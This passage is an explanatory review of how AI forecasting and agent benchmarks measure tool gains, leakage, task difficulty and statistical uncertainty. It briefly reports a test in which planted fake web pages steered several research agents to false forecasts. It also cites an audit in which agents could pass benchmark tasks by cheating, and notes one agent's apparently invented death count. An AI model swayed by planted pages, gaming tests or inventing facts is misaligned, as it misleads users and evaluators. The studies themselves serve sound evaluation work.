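Search can make a much larger difference. Suppose that 70% is an average: half of the events have a 90% chance, the other half have a 50% chance, and an agent with search can tell the two groups apart. Its average Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, a difference that about 70 questions are enough to detect. But its share of right answers stays at 70%, because it gets 90% of the first group right and 50% of the second. A benchmark that counts only right answers would show a tool gain of zero, even though search made the forecasts much more informative.

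### How FutureX produces and scores its questions

*FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces new forecasting questions every day. The team, led by researchers at ByteDance, had an AI agent collect 2,008 websites. Language models and then people narrowed these to 195, including news sites, government statistics, entertainment rankings and live market data. For most sites, a language model drafted question templates and people picked the best ones. One template is "What will be the highest point of {stock} on {date}?"

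Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, supply ready-made questions. The team drops harmful and subjective ones and most yes-or-no questions, which are too easy to guess. In one week of July 2025, this filtering cut 487 market questions to 36, while the templates produced 498.

Each model has up to 30 minutes per question and forecasts up to a week ahead. After the event, a program collects the answer from the website and scores the stored forecast. The difficulty levels depend on the answer format and on how much the outcome tends to fluctuate.

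| Level | Type of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than four options, one correct | Will the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum go up or down on a given day? |
| 2 | Many options, possibly several correct | Who will win the climbers' jersey at the Tour de France? |
| 3 | No options, fairly stable outcome | Which films will be in the top ten of a ticketing site's ratings? |
| 4 | No options, volatile outcome | How much will investors buy through a Shanghai–Hong Kong trading link on a given day? |

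Level 1 answers are either right or wrong. For level 2, the paper gives two different scoring rules. A single wrong option reduces the score to zero under the first rule but takes away only part of the credit under the second. If options A, B and C are correct and an agent picks A, B and D, it scores 0 under the first rule and 0.67 under the second.

For rankings, an exact match earns full credit, and any other answer earns up to 80%, depending on how many of the right items it includes. For numbers, the score is

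1 − (error / σ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the value over the past seven days. If the error is larger than σ, the score is zero. With σ at 20, an error of 10 earns 0.75 and an error of 20 earns nothing.

This rule limits how well anyone can do on unpredictable numbers. Suppose an index moves at random, so that its latest value is the best forecast. If its change by the target date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, an agent that submits the latest value scores about 0.48 on average, or about 0.18 if the standard deviation is three times σ. Search would still help, since a model that doesn't know the latest value would usually score zero, but no tool could bring the average close to 1.

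### The tool gain on FutureX rises and then falls

The first results cover 25 models and 1,272 events from 20 July to 3 August 2025. Models without tools did well at levels 1 and 2, where scoring about 60% apparently took little searching. One of them, Doubao-Seed1.6-Thinking, beat several agents with web search, including two "deep research" products built for long investigations. The gain from tools at these levels was therefore small.

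At level 3, agents with tools did significantly better than models without them. This level is most like a lookup, because a slowly changing film ranking will look much the same next week. At level 4, most models failed, and even the strongest often scored zero. The benefit of tools therefore grew from the first two levels to the third and shrank at the fourth.

Unpredictable outcomes probably explain some of the low level 4 scores, but not all of them. Zeng and colleagues had 40 professionals from accounting firms, consultancies and investment banks answer 300 questions, and the professionals clearly outscored the models at level 4. The comparison is rough because the professionals and the models did not answer exactly the same questions, but it suggests that the models had room to improve.

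The team also tested search separately from forecasting. It took 30 questions from levels 1 and 2 and asked the agents again a week after the answers had become known, so the agents only had to look them up. Grok-4 did best by a wide margin. SmolAgent, an open-source agent program, improved markedly with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with other models it improved little or got worse. Poor use of search limited those agents even when they no longer had to predict anything.

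In other cases, agents found the right facts but misjudged them. One question, from late July 2025, was how many people would die in that summer's California riots by the end of the month. The reference answer was zero. Grok-4 found a farmworker who had died after a fall during an immigration raid and a body near a looted area, but did not attribute either death to the riots. GPT-4o found the same two deaths, counted both and answered "1–5". Doubao's deep research agent reported about 13 deaths, most of them apparently made up.

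Search can also give an agent false information. In five trials, the researchers published a fake web page supporting an unlikely outcome and included its address in the question as "breaking news". Deep research agents from OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba adopted the false prediction every time, even though they had also read other sources. Google's agent never adopted it. These trials tested deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how often fake pages affect ordinary forecasts.

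By 2026, level 4 was no longer at the floor for the best agents. FutureX still had the same four levels in March 2026, weighted 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, according to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026). In one week of August, the agent in *Bathys* (2026) ranked first with an overall score of 72.06. Perfect scores on levels 1 to 3 would contribute only 60 points, so the agent must have scored at least 30% at level 4:

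(72.06 − 60) / 0.4 ≈ 30

The questions change every week, so part of the rise since 2025 could come from easier questions. The August ranking covers only 46 events. If each level had about the same number of questions, one level 4 question would be worth about 3.5 points, roughly the gap between first and second place. The ranking does not show how much search contributed, because there are no text-only scores for the same week. *FutureX-Pro* (2026) extends the benchmark to finance, retail, public health and natural disasters.

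### ForecastBench and the value of a market price

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions. Newer rounds have 500 questions, split evenly between "dataset" and "market" questions.

A program generates dataset questions by filling templates with data on armed conflicts, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia. For example, a question might be whether a share price will be higher on a certain date than it is today. An agent can estimate the chance by checking how often the price has risen over similar periods. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events with few useful precedents.

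Forecasters also see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36% means that the market gives the event about a 36% chance. ForecastBench's operators ran their own baseline models on the same questions with and without this price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, compares the results on a scale where higher is better:

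Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

The scores of people and AI systems also include an adjustment for how hard their questions were.

| Forecast on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 50.0 |
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copy of the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price raised the baseline models' score by about 16 points, but copying it would have raised the score further. The gain reflects the quality of the market's forecast rather than the models' skill in using it. A fair test of skill should treat the score from copying the price like a default-answer score. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw. None did clearly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi AI and the superforecasters came close.

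Many market questions also leave little room for skill. About half have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. If an event has a true chance of 97%, a forecaster who predicts 97% gets a Brier score of 0.029 on average, while one who knew the outcome would get 0.

Most of the evidence on news comes from another system. The paper on it, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), describes search as arguably the most important part of forecasting. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of the field, reports that the system did better on ForecastBench with repeated searches than with a single search. In a live test, removing search made its Brier score 3.6 times as high. With search, it scored 0.1002 on 64 live questions. If both results come from the same test, its score without search was about 0.36, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. In that case, it must have been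 confidently wrong on many questions without search, and part of the gain from search could have come simply from being less confident.

### The standing against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Cassi AI's system ranked highest, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also close. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

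The evidence that AI systems match superforecasters is weaker than it appears from the rankings. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in July 2024, and Dominus counts 39 people and only 57 resolved market questions. The AI systems answered different questions later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

The superforecasters' published market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The index includes the market's average Brier score across all questions, which had risen. On the 57 questions themselves, the superforecasters still had an average Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market.

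Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It says language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, though its sample is small. It also argues that an AI that relies on market trackers will follow the market's overreactions to news. The institute itself says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

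### Metaculus: professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus compares professional forecasters and AI systems, which it calls bots, more directly, because both answer the same questions in the same season. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts, so they can't copy them. In spring 2026, both groups answered 99 of the same questions, on topics such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots based on their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions wouldn't affect which bots made the team.

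Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season.

| Season | Points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The points are based on the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to the actual outcome. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, a gap of 20 points means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. If the professionals gave it 60%, the bots would have given it about 49%. At the summer gap of 0.26 points, the bots would have given it 59.8%.

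The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. A tie doesn't prove that they are equally good, though. In spring, for example, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have been almost five points better. The further narrowing from spring to summer could also be due to chance, but the improvement since mid-2025 is far larger than the uncertainty.

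Parity also holds only for a team of the best bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

### Which parts of a bot's design mattered

Metaculus runs simple bots of its own, which in mid-2025 did one internet search, forecast five times with the same prompt and combined the results. One of them came second in the second quarter of 2025, and Metaculus concluded that the choice of language model mattered more than the prompt. The prompt tells the bot to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

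Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* found that elaborate software mattered more in fall 2025, once most developers used leading models. The five best bots with elaborate software scored 5 to 11 points per question more than simple bots. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so this advantage was equivalent to very roughly six to twelve months of model progress.

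In spring 2026, for the first time in the series, none of Metaculus's simple bots reached the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several news and web searches in parallel and combined multiple forecasts. This fits the idea that better software helps, but some competing bots also used newer models than the simple bots did.

The surveys do not show which features to copy. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* correlated 33 features with the scores of up to 42 bots from the spring tournament. The strongest correlation, 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship, was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. With 33 tests, a few sizeable correlations should appear by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

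Several promising findings from fall also weakened or disappeared in spring. The correlation between the number of research sources and the score fell from 0.42 to 0.19. Limiting how close a forecast can get to 0% or 100% correlated with the score at 0.48 among fall's prize winners, but at −0.03 in the wider spring group. The groups differ, so these features could still help some bots.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a more controlled comparison, in which eleven bots all used DeepSeek-R1 but had different search setups. Their scores were too close to tell apart, so the choice of search service seems to matter little. Different services may find much the same news, which would explain why the choice matters little even though removing search from AIA Forecaster had a large effect.

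### How tests on past events leak the answer

Live tests take days or months to produce a score, so developers also test agents on past events, which the agent must forecast as if they had not happened yet. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such tests can leak the answer in many ways, and that a good score may not carry over to real forecasting.

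Training data is one source of leaks. For example, a model tested on ZephyrusBench may have learned about famous storms in training. Telling a model to ignore such information doesn't work well. The Metaculus review cites a study in which models told to ignore outcomes they had learned in training had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that hadn't learned the outcomes.

Search can leak the outcome too. Suppose an agent has to forecast a past presidential election and can open only articles published before it. One of those articles may have a sidebar, added later, with a headline about the new president. Search engines can also record the wrong publication date, or rank an old article highly because later events made it important.

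The way a developer selects questions can reveal their answers. Suppose a developer builds a test in 2026 from questions that already have an answer, and one of them is whether a certain company will go bankrupt by 2030. The answer must be "yes", because a "no" would not be certain until 2030.

These leaks can distort the tool gain in either direction. If search finds the outcome, the forecast becomes a lookup and the gain looks too large. If both systems learned the outcome in training, the baseline is already high and search can add little.

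Small leaks matter because good forecasters' scores are so close together. In a test on past ForecastBench questions, AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. If the true scores were equal, leaked answers to about 3% of the questions could produce that gap:

(0.111 − 0.108) / 0.111 ≈ 2.7%

Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If leaks were spread independently, an agent that reads 30 results per question would see at least one leak on about 39% of questions. Leaks probably cluster on some questions, and not every leak gives away the full answer. Even so, leaks at this rate could explain such a small lead.

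A saved copy of the web can prevent many leaks from search. FutureSearch uses one for BTF-3, a set of 2,386 questions about past events. Its best agent scored 0.116, with an interval from 0.109 to 0.123. Even with this many questions, the uncertainty is larger than AIA Forecaster's lead. According to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), the disadvantage is that agents can't explore the live web and have fewer tools. A saved copy also doesn't stop a model from remembering events in its training data, so the events must be more recent than that data.

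The Metaculus review, from May 2026, largely agrees with Paleka and colleagues. It does not accept tests on past events as proof that bots match superforecasters, but considers them useful for development when the cutoff is strict. Several bots that did well in such tests later did well on live questions. AIA Forecaster, for example, scored 0.1002 on live questions, although 64 questions were too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

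## Hard tasks selected or generated because models fail them

Some benchmarks use models' results to decide which tasks count as hard. This can restrict the tool gain before anyone compares an agent with a baseline. If a benchmark keeps only tasks that the text-only baseline fails, the baseline scores 0% and the gain can't be negative. If it keeps only tasks that the agent fails with tools, the gain can't be positive. ZephyrusBench avoids this particular problem because it sets its difficulty levels by how complex the tool use is.

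*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes recent benchmarks whose makers drop questions that enough models answer correctly. It classifies this as circular analysis if the same models are then scored on the remaining questions. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If the makers keep only the 400 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores about 60%, although they did equally well on the full set.

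### Tasks that models can't solve without tools

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced When2Tool, a benchmark that tests whether agents can tell when they need a tool. Each of its 18 environments has its own tools and 50 test tasks at each of three levels. The environments cover three reasons why a model might need help.

| Reason | Easy | Medium | Hard |
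|---|---|---|---|
| The calculation is too large | 20 + 20 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | (39,006,255,142 × 342,002,902,703) − 702,386,298 |
| The model doesn't know the fact | The capital of France | The chemical symbol for tin | The coolant class of "Taskforce Nimbus-73", an invented entity |
| There are too many steps to trace | The output of a one-line program | The output of a short loop | The output of a loop that runs 111 times |

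The hard tasks are much harder than the easy ones for a model without tools, but barely harder for a model with them. A calculator multiplies billions as easily as tens, and a search of the supplied documents finds the invented fact. Tools must therefore help most on the hard tasks, as long as the model uses them properly.

To check the levels, Sun and colleagues ran six models without tools. In a separate test, they left the tools available but told the models not to use them. The last column below shows how much accuracy fell in this second test compared with the default instructions, excluding the three environments whose tasks need a chain of tool calls.

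| Level | Score without tools | Largest possible tool gain | Loss when told not to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.4% | 30.6 points | 18.1 points |
| Medium | 54.4% | 45.6 points | 26.7 points |
| Hard | 15.5% | 84.5 points | 41.4 points |

The losses probably understate what the tools add, because the models didn't fully comply. Qwen3-32B, for example, still made 451 tool calls, down from 2,404. The benefit of tools still clearly grows from level to level, the reverse of the weather result. The two results are compatible because every hard When2Tool task comes with a tool that can supply the answer or the steps toward it, whereas no tool on ZephyrusBench can look up which storms a disaster database lists.

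Without tools, models still score above zero on the hard questions, partly because some answers are well known or easy to guess. One hard question is whether 104,729 is prime. It is the 10,000th prime, and a random yes or no would be right half the time.

Tools can also lower scores on this benchmark when a model handles them badly. On tasks that need three tool calls in a row, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 21.2% with its default instructions and 26.7% when told not to use tools. It scored 60.6% when told to think about whether it needed a tool and to use tools sparingly. The same request to think first lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on single-call tasks from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model described the tool calls it would make but hardly ever produced a valid one.

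### Web tasks that failed 25 times

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) studies planning instead of tools, but its hard level has the same problem. It uses 381 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop, a map and a software platform. An agent without a planning module tried each task five times with each of five models. Tasks were labeled easy if all 25 attempts succeeded (14 tasks) and hard if all 25 failed (158), with the other 209 in between. Planning therefore could not lower the recorded score on hard tasks or raise it on easy ones.

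In the main experiment, one model wrote a plan and another carried it out. The researchers tested nine pairings of models and four plan formats: a numbered list, a checklist, pseudocode and a narrative. They ran each combination five times on each task. Between them, the planning agents solved 45 of the 158 hard tasks at least once. Individual combinations solved between 4 and 17.

Zambrano and colleagues attribute all of these successes to planning, since the agent without a plan had never solved the tasks. They overlook regression to the mean. Cases chosen for their extreme results are extreme partly because of luck, which doesn't carry over to the next test. Students with the lowest marks on an exam, for example, tend to do somewhat better on a second one, even without extra teaching.

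Take a task that the agent without a plan solves 5% of the time. The probability that it fails 25 times in a row is

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

so out of 100 such tasks, about 28 would count as hard. If the same agent then made five new attempts at each of those 28, it would solve about six of them at least once. The score would rise from zero without any improvement in the agent.

The next table gives the same calculation for other success rates. The last column uses 180 attempts because the 36 combinations of models and plan formats were each run five times.

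| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of failing all 25 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 5 new attempts | Chance of at least one success in 180 new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 5% | 84% |
| 2% | 60% | 10% | 97% |
| 5% | 28% | 23% | over 99% |
| 10% | 7% | 41% | over 99% |

Even a task with a 1% success rate would probably end up at the hard level, and at least one model would then probably solve it during the planning experiment. The 45 solved tasks are therefore weak evidence that planning helps. This calculation assumes that all attempts are equally likely to succeed, although the models differ in strength.

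After one run with each of the five models, 188 of the study's tasks were still unsolved. Four more runs per model, again without plans, solved 30 of them. The researchers acknowledge that the hard set was still shrinking and that more runs could reduce it further.

They also resampled their results and found that the intervals for the share of tasks solved stayed above zero, which they take as proof that chance does not explain the gains. The intervals show that agents with plans sometimes succeed on these tasks, but not that an agent without a plan never would, because a true success rate of up to about 11% on any single task is still plausible after 25 failures.

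Better evidence that planning helped comes from how often the successes repeated. If an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task on each run and solves it at least once in five runs, it will usually have solved it exactly once, so on average about 22% of the runs on such tasks succeed. With plans, the figure was between 30% and 85%, so some of these tasks had evidently become much easier. Planning is the likeliest reason, but the temperature setting also differed. The model that carried out the plans ran at 0, which makes its output as predictable as possible, while the original agent ran at 0.4.

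The planning experiment lacks a control in which the agent attempts the 158 tasks afresh without plans. Running each of the experiment's three models five times on every task would take 2,370 attempts, compared with the 28,440 attempts the experiment made with prepared plans.

### Questions that one model got wrong once

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues used a much weaker filter. A draft question qualified if any one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. A question that all five models answer correctly 95% of the time would still have a good chance of qualifying:

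1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The best models' single-try scores of 96% to 98% are unsurprising, because many of the questions were probably never very hard for models and 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after the team had finished collecting questions. The models worked without tools, so adding tools could raise those scores by at most 2 to 4 points. Consistency, which the benchmark mainly measures, has more room for improvement.

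The team also had to make sure that the questions were easy for people. Four people answered each of 315 original questions without a calculator or the internet, and the team dropped any question that fewer than three got right. Individual people were right 80.3% of the time on all 315 questions and 90.8% on the 136 that remained after all checks. A new group of people would probably score a little below 90.8%, because regression to the mean applies to people too. The filter removed questions that two people missed through carelessness and kept questions that people got right by a lucky guess.

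### Building hard tasks from their solutions

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates hard tasks automatically instead of searching for them. Its method, TASTE, extends τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company, and another language model plays the customer. The agent passes if its tool calls leave the company's database in the correct final state.

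Authors of such tasks usually write a story first and then work out which tool calls solve it. In the semi-synthetic weather pipeline, too, a claim from a report comes first and the code that tests it comes second. TASTE reverses the order:

1. A program generates sequences of tool names, choosing each tool according to the two before it. A language model judges whether each sequence could solve a realistic request, and the program adjusts its choices over 3,000 rounds.
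2. The program draws 2,000 sequences and groups similar ones together. It takes the most typical sequence from each group, for a total of 50 for the airline and 114 for each of the other two companies.
3. A language model invents a situation that calls for the sequence. It writes the customer's instructions and the database records.
4. Automatic checks and a test agent establish whether the task is solvable.
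5. A stronger language model makes the task harder without changing the correct tool calls. The customer may become vague, uncooperative or mistaken, and the database may gain decoys, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats. The checks then run again. If the harder version fails them, the method tries milder ones and finally falls back on the original.

In simplified form, the program in the first step weights each possible next tool by

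(frequency in plausible sequences) / (frequency in implausible sequences)

Suppose an agent has just cancelled a booking. If a refund comes next in 10% of plausible sequences and 2% of implausible ones, its weight is 5. If a change to the cancelled booking comes next in 1% of plausible sequences and 20% of implausible ones, its weight is 0.05. The program would choose the refund 100 times as often as the change. For the airline, the language model accepted 6.7% of sequences when choices were random and 86.7% after training.

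The 278 tasks cost $725 to generate. They are also more varied than the original tasks. The 50 original airline tasks use only 30 different tool sequences, while each of the 50 new ones uses its own.

The test agent in the fourth step checks whether each task is valid. It gets the correct tool calls as a hint, but in random order and with some details missing. If it solves the task with that help, the task counts as solvable. Keren and colleagues tried this check on older τ²-Bench tasks that other researchers had already reviewed. The check passed 75% of the valid airline tasks and 83% of the valid retail tasks. Of the tasks it passed, 100% of the airline tasks and 97% of the retail tasks were valid.

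These last two figures depend on how few of the older tasks were faulty. For retail, they imply that the check passed about two of the nine faulty tasks. If half of the newly generated tasks were faulty, only about 79% of those that passed the same check would be valid. However, the researchers examined all 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and found them all valid.

**How far do scores drop?** The table compares the corrected version of τ²-Bench with the new tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the customer.

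| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% → 21% | 79% → 36% | 35% → 27% |
| Qwen 32B | 50% → 13% | 48% → 27% | 40% → 38% |

Longer solutions explain part of the drop. The average airline solution grew from 2.8 tool calls to 11.4, about four times as many. If each call carried the same risk of error as before, an agent that scored 72% on the old tasks would score 0.72⁴, or about 27%, on the new ones. The new tasks also separated two models that had both scored 72% on the old ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored 34%, fairly close to this estimate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64%.

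In tests on airline and retail tasks, the fifth step lowered success rates by 36% to 55% when Gemini 3 made the changes and by 16% to 37% when GPT-5.2 did. Keren and colleagues chose Gemini 3 because it lowered them more. So although TASTE does not discard tasks that agents solve, the agents' failures influenced its design.

An agent without tools couldn't change the database, so it could pass only the tasks where the right outcome is to change nothing. The gain from tools is therefore probably close to the agent's score with tools, and it shrinks as the tasks get harder, because Keren and colleagues made them harder for agents that have tools. On When2Tool, the gain grows with difficulty, because Sun and colleagues made the tasks harder for models without tools.

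### What makes a workflow fail

Making a task longer or more complex hurts some agents more than others, depending on their weaknesses. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) demonstrates this with an artificial workflow of eight operations, some of which have to wait for others. The agent picks one of several options for each operation, and any mistake ends the run. The right option depends on a stored number, and the stored numbers change as the work proceeds.

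Most of the tests used simple programs, not language models, and the researchers gave each program a known weakness.

| Weakness of the program | Change to the workflow | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the required order | Longest chain of dependent operations grows from 1 to 8 | 100% → 0% |
| Checks one option, then guesses | Options per operation rise from 2 to 8 | 100% → 0% |
| Remembers only two stored numbers | Stored numbers rise from 1 to 8, with no reminders of their current values | 100% → about 1% |

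A program with none of these weaknesses succeeded every time. Longer chains ruined the first program's performance but barely affected the other two. Reminders of the current values completely solved the third program's problem. Chain length is therefore a poor general measure of difficulty, and a hard level based on it would be hard only for some agents.

Missing information is different because no agent can make up for it. In one version, the stored numbers changed at random after every operation, and the agent saw only the first set. It then had to guess seven times. With four options per operation, even the best possible agent would complete the workflow with a probability of

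(1/4)⁷ = 1/16,384

This resembles a forecasting question whose answer the available data don't settle.

As on GAIA, a score of zero doesn't prove that success is impossible. In one condition, the program that ignored the order had a known success rate of 1 in 70, yet it failed all 256 runs. Zambrano and colleagues' rule of 25 failures would have put such a task at the hard level.

The evidence on language models is very limited. In one small test, GPT-6 Luna completed 8 of 16 workflows, and seven of its eight failures came from picking a wrong option. A model with half a billion parameters completed none of 256 under any condition, a floor effect that prevents its results from showing any difference between conditions.

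### Predicting difficulty before any run

Running many agents on every candidate task is expensive, so Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried to predict difficulty from the task descriptions. They used results for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. First they estimated each task's actual difficulty with a standard model from psychological testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

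An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is a point higher succeeds 73% of the time. Fitting this formula to all the results gives each agent one ability score and each task one difficulty score. The fit accounts for some tasks having been attempted by stronger agents than others.

The predictions used features such as the length of the description, the wording of the reasoning Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about the task, and the uncertainty in several small language models' predictions of each next word of that reasoning. Krsteski and Meyer measured success with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

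| Prediction | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Length of the description only | 0.086 |
| All features | 0.399 |
| All features, for a benchmark not used in training | 0.225 |

A correlation of 0.399 is useful but far from precise. In a similar test, the method picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark 68% of the time, or 60% if it had not seen that benchmark before, compared with 50% for random guessing. The method might help benchmark makers decide which draft tasks to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

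A model's internal activity can reveal more, at least on a benchmark with clear-cut levels. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of a model that had read a question but not yet begun to answer. Given one task the model could solve without tools and one it couldn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. Prediction was easier here, however, because the training and test tasks came from the same environments and the classifier only had to predict one model's results.

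### Hard tasks and unfair tasks

A task that turns out much harder than predicted may be faulty. Krsteski and Meyer give an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Their method predicted that the task would be about average in difficulty for the benchmark, but only 9% of attempts succeeded. An OpenAI audit had already flagged the task for missing information. Krsteski and Meyer present only one such case, so it is unclear how reliably the method finds faults.

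Faults seem common in tasks that models fail. According to Krsteski and Meyer, an OpenAI audit found significant problems with the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 frequently failed SWE-bench Verified tasks. Kelly and colleagues audited the 251 groups of questions that had passed their test with people and dropped 115 of them, or 46%. The reasons included ambiguous images or wording, wrong reference answers and problems with automatic grading.

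When benchmark makers keep only tasks that every model fails, the share of impossible tasks rises, because they discard many sound tasks but never an impossible one. This filter does help remove tasks that agents can pass by cheating, since those look easy. Bercovich cites an audit of five benchmarks for command-line agents in which cheating was possible on more than 15% of the tasks.

Bercovich recommends running an agent on a task about five times and reading the logs to see what the failures have in common. If the failures come from the conceptual work that Bercovich regards as real difficulty, the task may be a good one. The task is probably unfair if the agent runs out of memory because of a limit that the instructions don't mention, or if the tests reject a working solution for using a different software library. A task may also be unfair if its reference solution goes straight to the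 fix without first investigating the problem, because the solution's author may have relied on knowledge that the agent can't get.

Time limits can also create artificial difficulty. When Bercovich and other Terminal-Bench contributors told agents how many minutes they had left, expecting it to help, the agents began to act irrationally toward the end.

Making a task larger does not in itself improve it by Bercovich's standard, so TASTE's decoys are more interesting than its longer sequences. An agent that books a full flight has skipped a check that any competent travel agent would make.

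## How to read a gain of a few points

Tools raised GPT-5-Mini's score on ZephyrusBench by 44.2 points, far more than chance could produce. Differences between agents are often much smaller. The Reflective agent, which can inspect its results before it answers, beat the Direct agent by 2.7 points with GPT-5-Mini, 1.2 with GPT-5.2 and 0.8 with gpt-oss-120b. Only the 2.7-point gain is likely to be more than luck, and even it might not carry over to new kinds of weather questions.

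### The standard error of a score

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For a share *p* of right answers on *n* independent questions, it is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With GPT-5.2, the Reflective agent answered 58.9% of 2,230 questions correctly, which gives

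√(0.589 × 0.411 / 2,230) ≈ 0.0104, or 1.04 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured score, here from 56.9% to 60.9%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true score about 95% of the time.

The Direct agent's 57.7% has a standard error of 1.05 points. The gap between the two scores is less certain than either score, because both can be off:

√(1.04² + 1.05²) ≈ 1.5 points

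The 1.2-point lead is therefore only 0.8 standard errors. Two equally good agents would differ in score by at least that much about 42% of the time.

| Model | Reflective minus Direct | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | +2.7 points | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | +1.2 points | +0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.8 points | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.5 points | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | −7.0 points | −4.7 |

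Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, since chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. With five comparisons, the probability that chance produces at least one such difference rises to about 23%, so a common correction raises the threshold to 2.6 standard errors. Only the Qwen3-30B result passes that threshold, and there the Reflective agent did worse than the Direct agent, mainly because it gave fewer valid answers. Averaged over all five models, the Reflective agent scored 1.2 points lower.

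### Comparing two agents on the same questions

Both agents answered the same questions and probably struggled with many of the same ones, but the calculation so far treats them as if each had answered a separate set. An unusually hard sample of questions would lower both scores and barely change the gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends comparing two models question by question.

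Only the questions on which the agents disagree affect the gap. If they disagree on a share *d* of the questions and the gap is *g*, the standard error of the gap is

√((*d* − *g*²) / *n*)

Suppose the two GPT-5.2 agents disagree on 10% of the questions, or 223. If the Reflective agent is right on 125 of these and the Direct agent on 98, the gap is 27 questions, or 1.2 points. The standard error falls from 1.5 to about 0.7 points. The gap is now 1.8 standard errors, still just short of significance.

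We can't tell from the published totals how often the agents disagree. If they disagreed on 10% of the questions, the correlation between their results would be about 0.8, whereas the correlations in Miller's invented examples range from 0.37 to 0.64. The 1.2-point lead is significant only if the agents disagree on less than about 8% of the questions. GPT-5-Mini's 2.7-point lead is significant if they disagree on less than about 42%. Two agents with these scores would disagree on 48% if their results were unrelated, so the 2.7-point lead would probably be significant in a paired test.

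### Questions built from the same template

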